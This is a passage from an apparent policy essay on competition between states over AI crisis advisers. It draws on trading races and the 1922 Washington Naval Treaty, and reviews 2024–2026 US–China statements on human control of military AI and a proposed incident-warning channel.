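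The analogy with trading is weaker in other respects. In trading races, the first trader takes everything and has hardly anything to decide. A government that responds to a crisis an hour later, with a better understanding of it, may do better than one that responds first. Traders also repeat their races thousands of times a day and can measure how much each millisecond earns them, while governments have few crises to learn from. Trading races give investors slightly worse prices, and a rule that prevented nine-tenths of the races would prevent about nine-tenths of that harm. But a notice period that nine governments in ten respected might still fail in the one crisis that led to war.

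Even exchanges, which can impose auctions on their customers, have been slow to do so. Budish and two other economists later argued that exchanges have little reason to end the race because they earn money by selling fast connections to the traders in it. Companies that sell AI advisers to governments might have a similar interest in keeping the race between states going.

### The Washington Naval Treaty

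The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty in February 1922 to stop a race in battleships that all of them found expensive. Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, had opened the negotiations by offering to scrap 30 American capital ships, finished or under construction, if Britain and Japan made cuts of their own. Capital ships were the largest warships, chiefly battleships. The treaty gave each country a total weight for them:

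| Country | Capital ships (tons) | Share of the American total |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 100% |
| Britain | 525,000 | 100% |
| Japan | 315,000 | 60% |
| France | 175,000 | 33% |
| Italy | 175,000 | 33% |

The countries also agreed not to start new capital ships for ten years, with a few exceptions. The treaty reflects the same logic as cancelling gains. If the ratio between two fleets decides who would win, both can shrink by the same proportion without either becoming weaker relative to the other.

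Japan's naval planners cared a great deal about the exact ratio. They wanted a fleet 70% as large as the American one and got 60%. Under Lanchester's square law, a fleet with 60% as many ships has 36% of the fighting strength, while one with 70% has 49%. Japan accepted the lower figure partly because the United States and Britain promised not to strengthen their bases in much of the western Pacific, which made it harder for them to fight near Japan. Japan could also hardly afford to keep building. Its navy was taking roughly a third of the national budget, and the United States could easily have outbuilt it.

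The treaty worked for battleships, but competition moved to cruisers. A cruiser could weigh no more than 10,000 tons and carry guns no larger than 8 inches, but the treaty set no limit on how many a country could build. Several navies were soon building cruisers of the maximum size. A conference in Geneva in 1927 failed to agree on a limit, mainly because Britain wanted many cruisers to protect its trade routes and the United States wanted fewer, larger ones. In 1930, a conference in London extended the limits to cruisers, destroyers and submarines.

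A limit on AI advisers could shift competition in the same way. If two states banned AI advice on nuclear warning, their staffs might put more effort into AI intelligence summaries or targeting tools. The summaries would still influence how officials see a warning, and the targeting tools could strengthen the incentive to move first. The limit might still be worthwhile, as it was for battleships, but negotiators would need to know where the effort was likely to shift. A required delay before action may be harder to get around, since it applies whichever tool a staff has used.

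The treaty ended because Japan no longer accepted its assigned ratio. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. A fixed ratio suits a state that is satisfied with its standing, but not one that expects to rise. This would make a similar agreement on AI advisers difficult. An equal ban would remove whatever lead the United States has in using them, and a ratio that preserved that lead would require China to accept second place.

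Advisers also have no equivalent of tonnage. A government could count users, queries or computing power, but none of these measures the quality of the advice. Reciprocal limits also require each side to be able to check the other, and AI, as Rendall and colleagues put it, "escapes easy counting", unlike planes or missiles. A country that broke the naval treaty needed years to finish a battleship, which gave its rivals time to respond, but a government could reinstall an adviser in days. Trading concessions across areas is probably the part of the naval case that carries over best. Hughes and his colleagues got Japan to accept less in one area by conceding something in another, and a state that leads in AI advice might have to do the same.

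### What the United States and China have agreed

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made the same commitment in 2022 without waiting for China. They could do so because none of them wanted a machine to make that decision, so they gave up almost nothing. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would respect such a limit. They point to the Soviet Union's "dead hand", a system for automating a retaliatory launch, and suggest that a weaker state losing ground might be tempted by something similar.

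Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to discuss a wider range of subjects. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, they also agreed to call AI "super intelligence". Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November. Before the two leaders met again, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, listed the dialogue's aims, which Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* gives as preventing misunderstandings, sharing good practice in testing advanced models, keeping human judgement in control, and setting up a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents.

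Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* adds that, according to Fox News, Trump said both leaders wanted regulations. The Chinese account is vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a report by the state news agency Xinhua that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

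The agreement doesn't appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. The two governments would also have to decide which military actions count as major and how much a human has to do, including whether it is enough for an officer to approve a recommendation after ten seconds.

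AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent said the agreement had "nothing to do with competition" and, in the same interview, that American laboratories had to keep their lead. The two leaders may have been able to agree because the agreement was separate from that competition. If neither wants AI to start a major operation by itself, the promise requires neither to give anything up, so it is weak evidence of whether they would accept a limit that did.

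The promise also does not limit AI advisers, because humans already make the decisions when they use them. Kitsch Liao, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council think tank in Washington, told VOA that the Chinese military has tried to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. He also warned that commanders under pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless governments define which decisions humans must make. An agreement to address this reliance would need to cover the time between a recommendation and an action, or the kinds of questions staff may ask an AI adviser.

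The warning channel may be more useful than the promise. If one side's adviser raises a false alarm, the other side can use the channel to explain what its forces are doing. The channel could also provide some of the reassurance that both sides need to cooperate in a stag hunt. Neither side has to give up an adviser to use it, so even a government that expects to keep its lead has little reason to refuse.

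Bono makes the related argument that companies facing the same attacker spend too much on private defence and share too little information about attacks. When one company strengthens its defences, the attacker may turn to another, so much of that spending only shifts the damage to other companies. Information about attacks helps every company that receives it, but each has too little reason to share it. Bono hasn't formally derived either conclusion for a whole population of companies.

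The United States and China aren't allies against a common attacker, and neither would reveal a flaw it could use against the other. But some failures threaten both. If a third party learned to feed false reports to widely used language models, or if a common open-weight model regularly mistook exercises for attacks, each government would be safer if the other knew. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.
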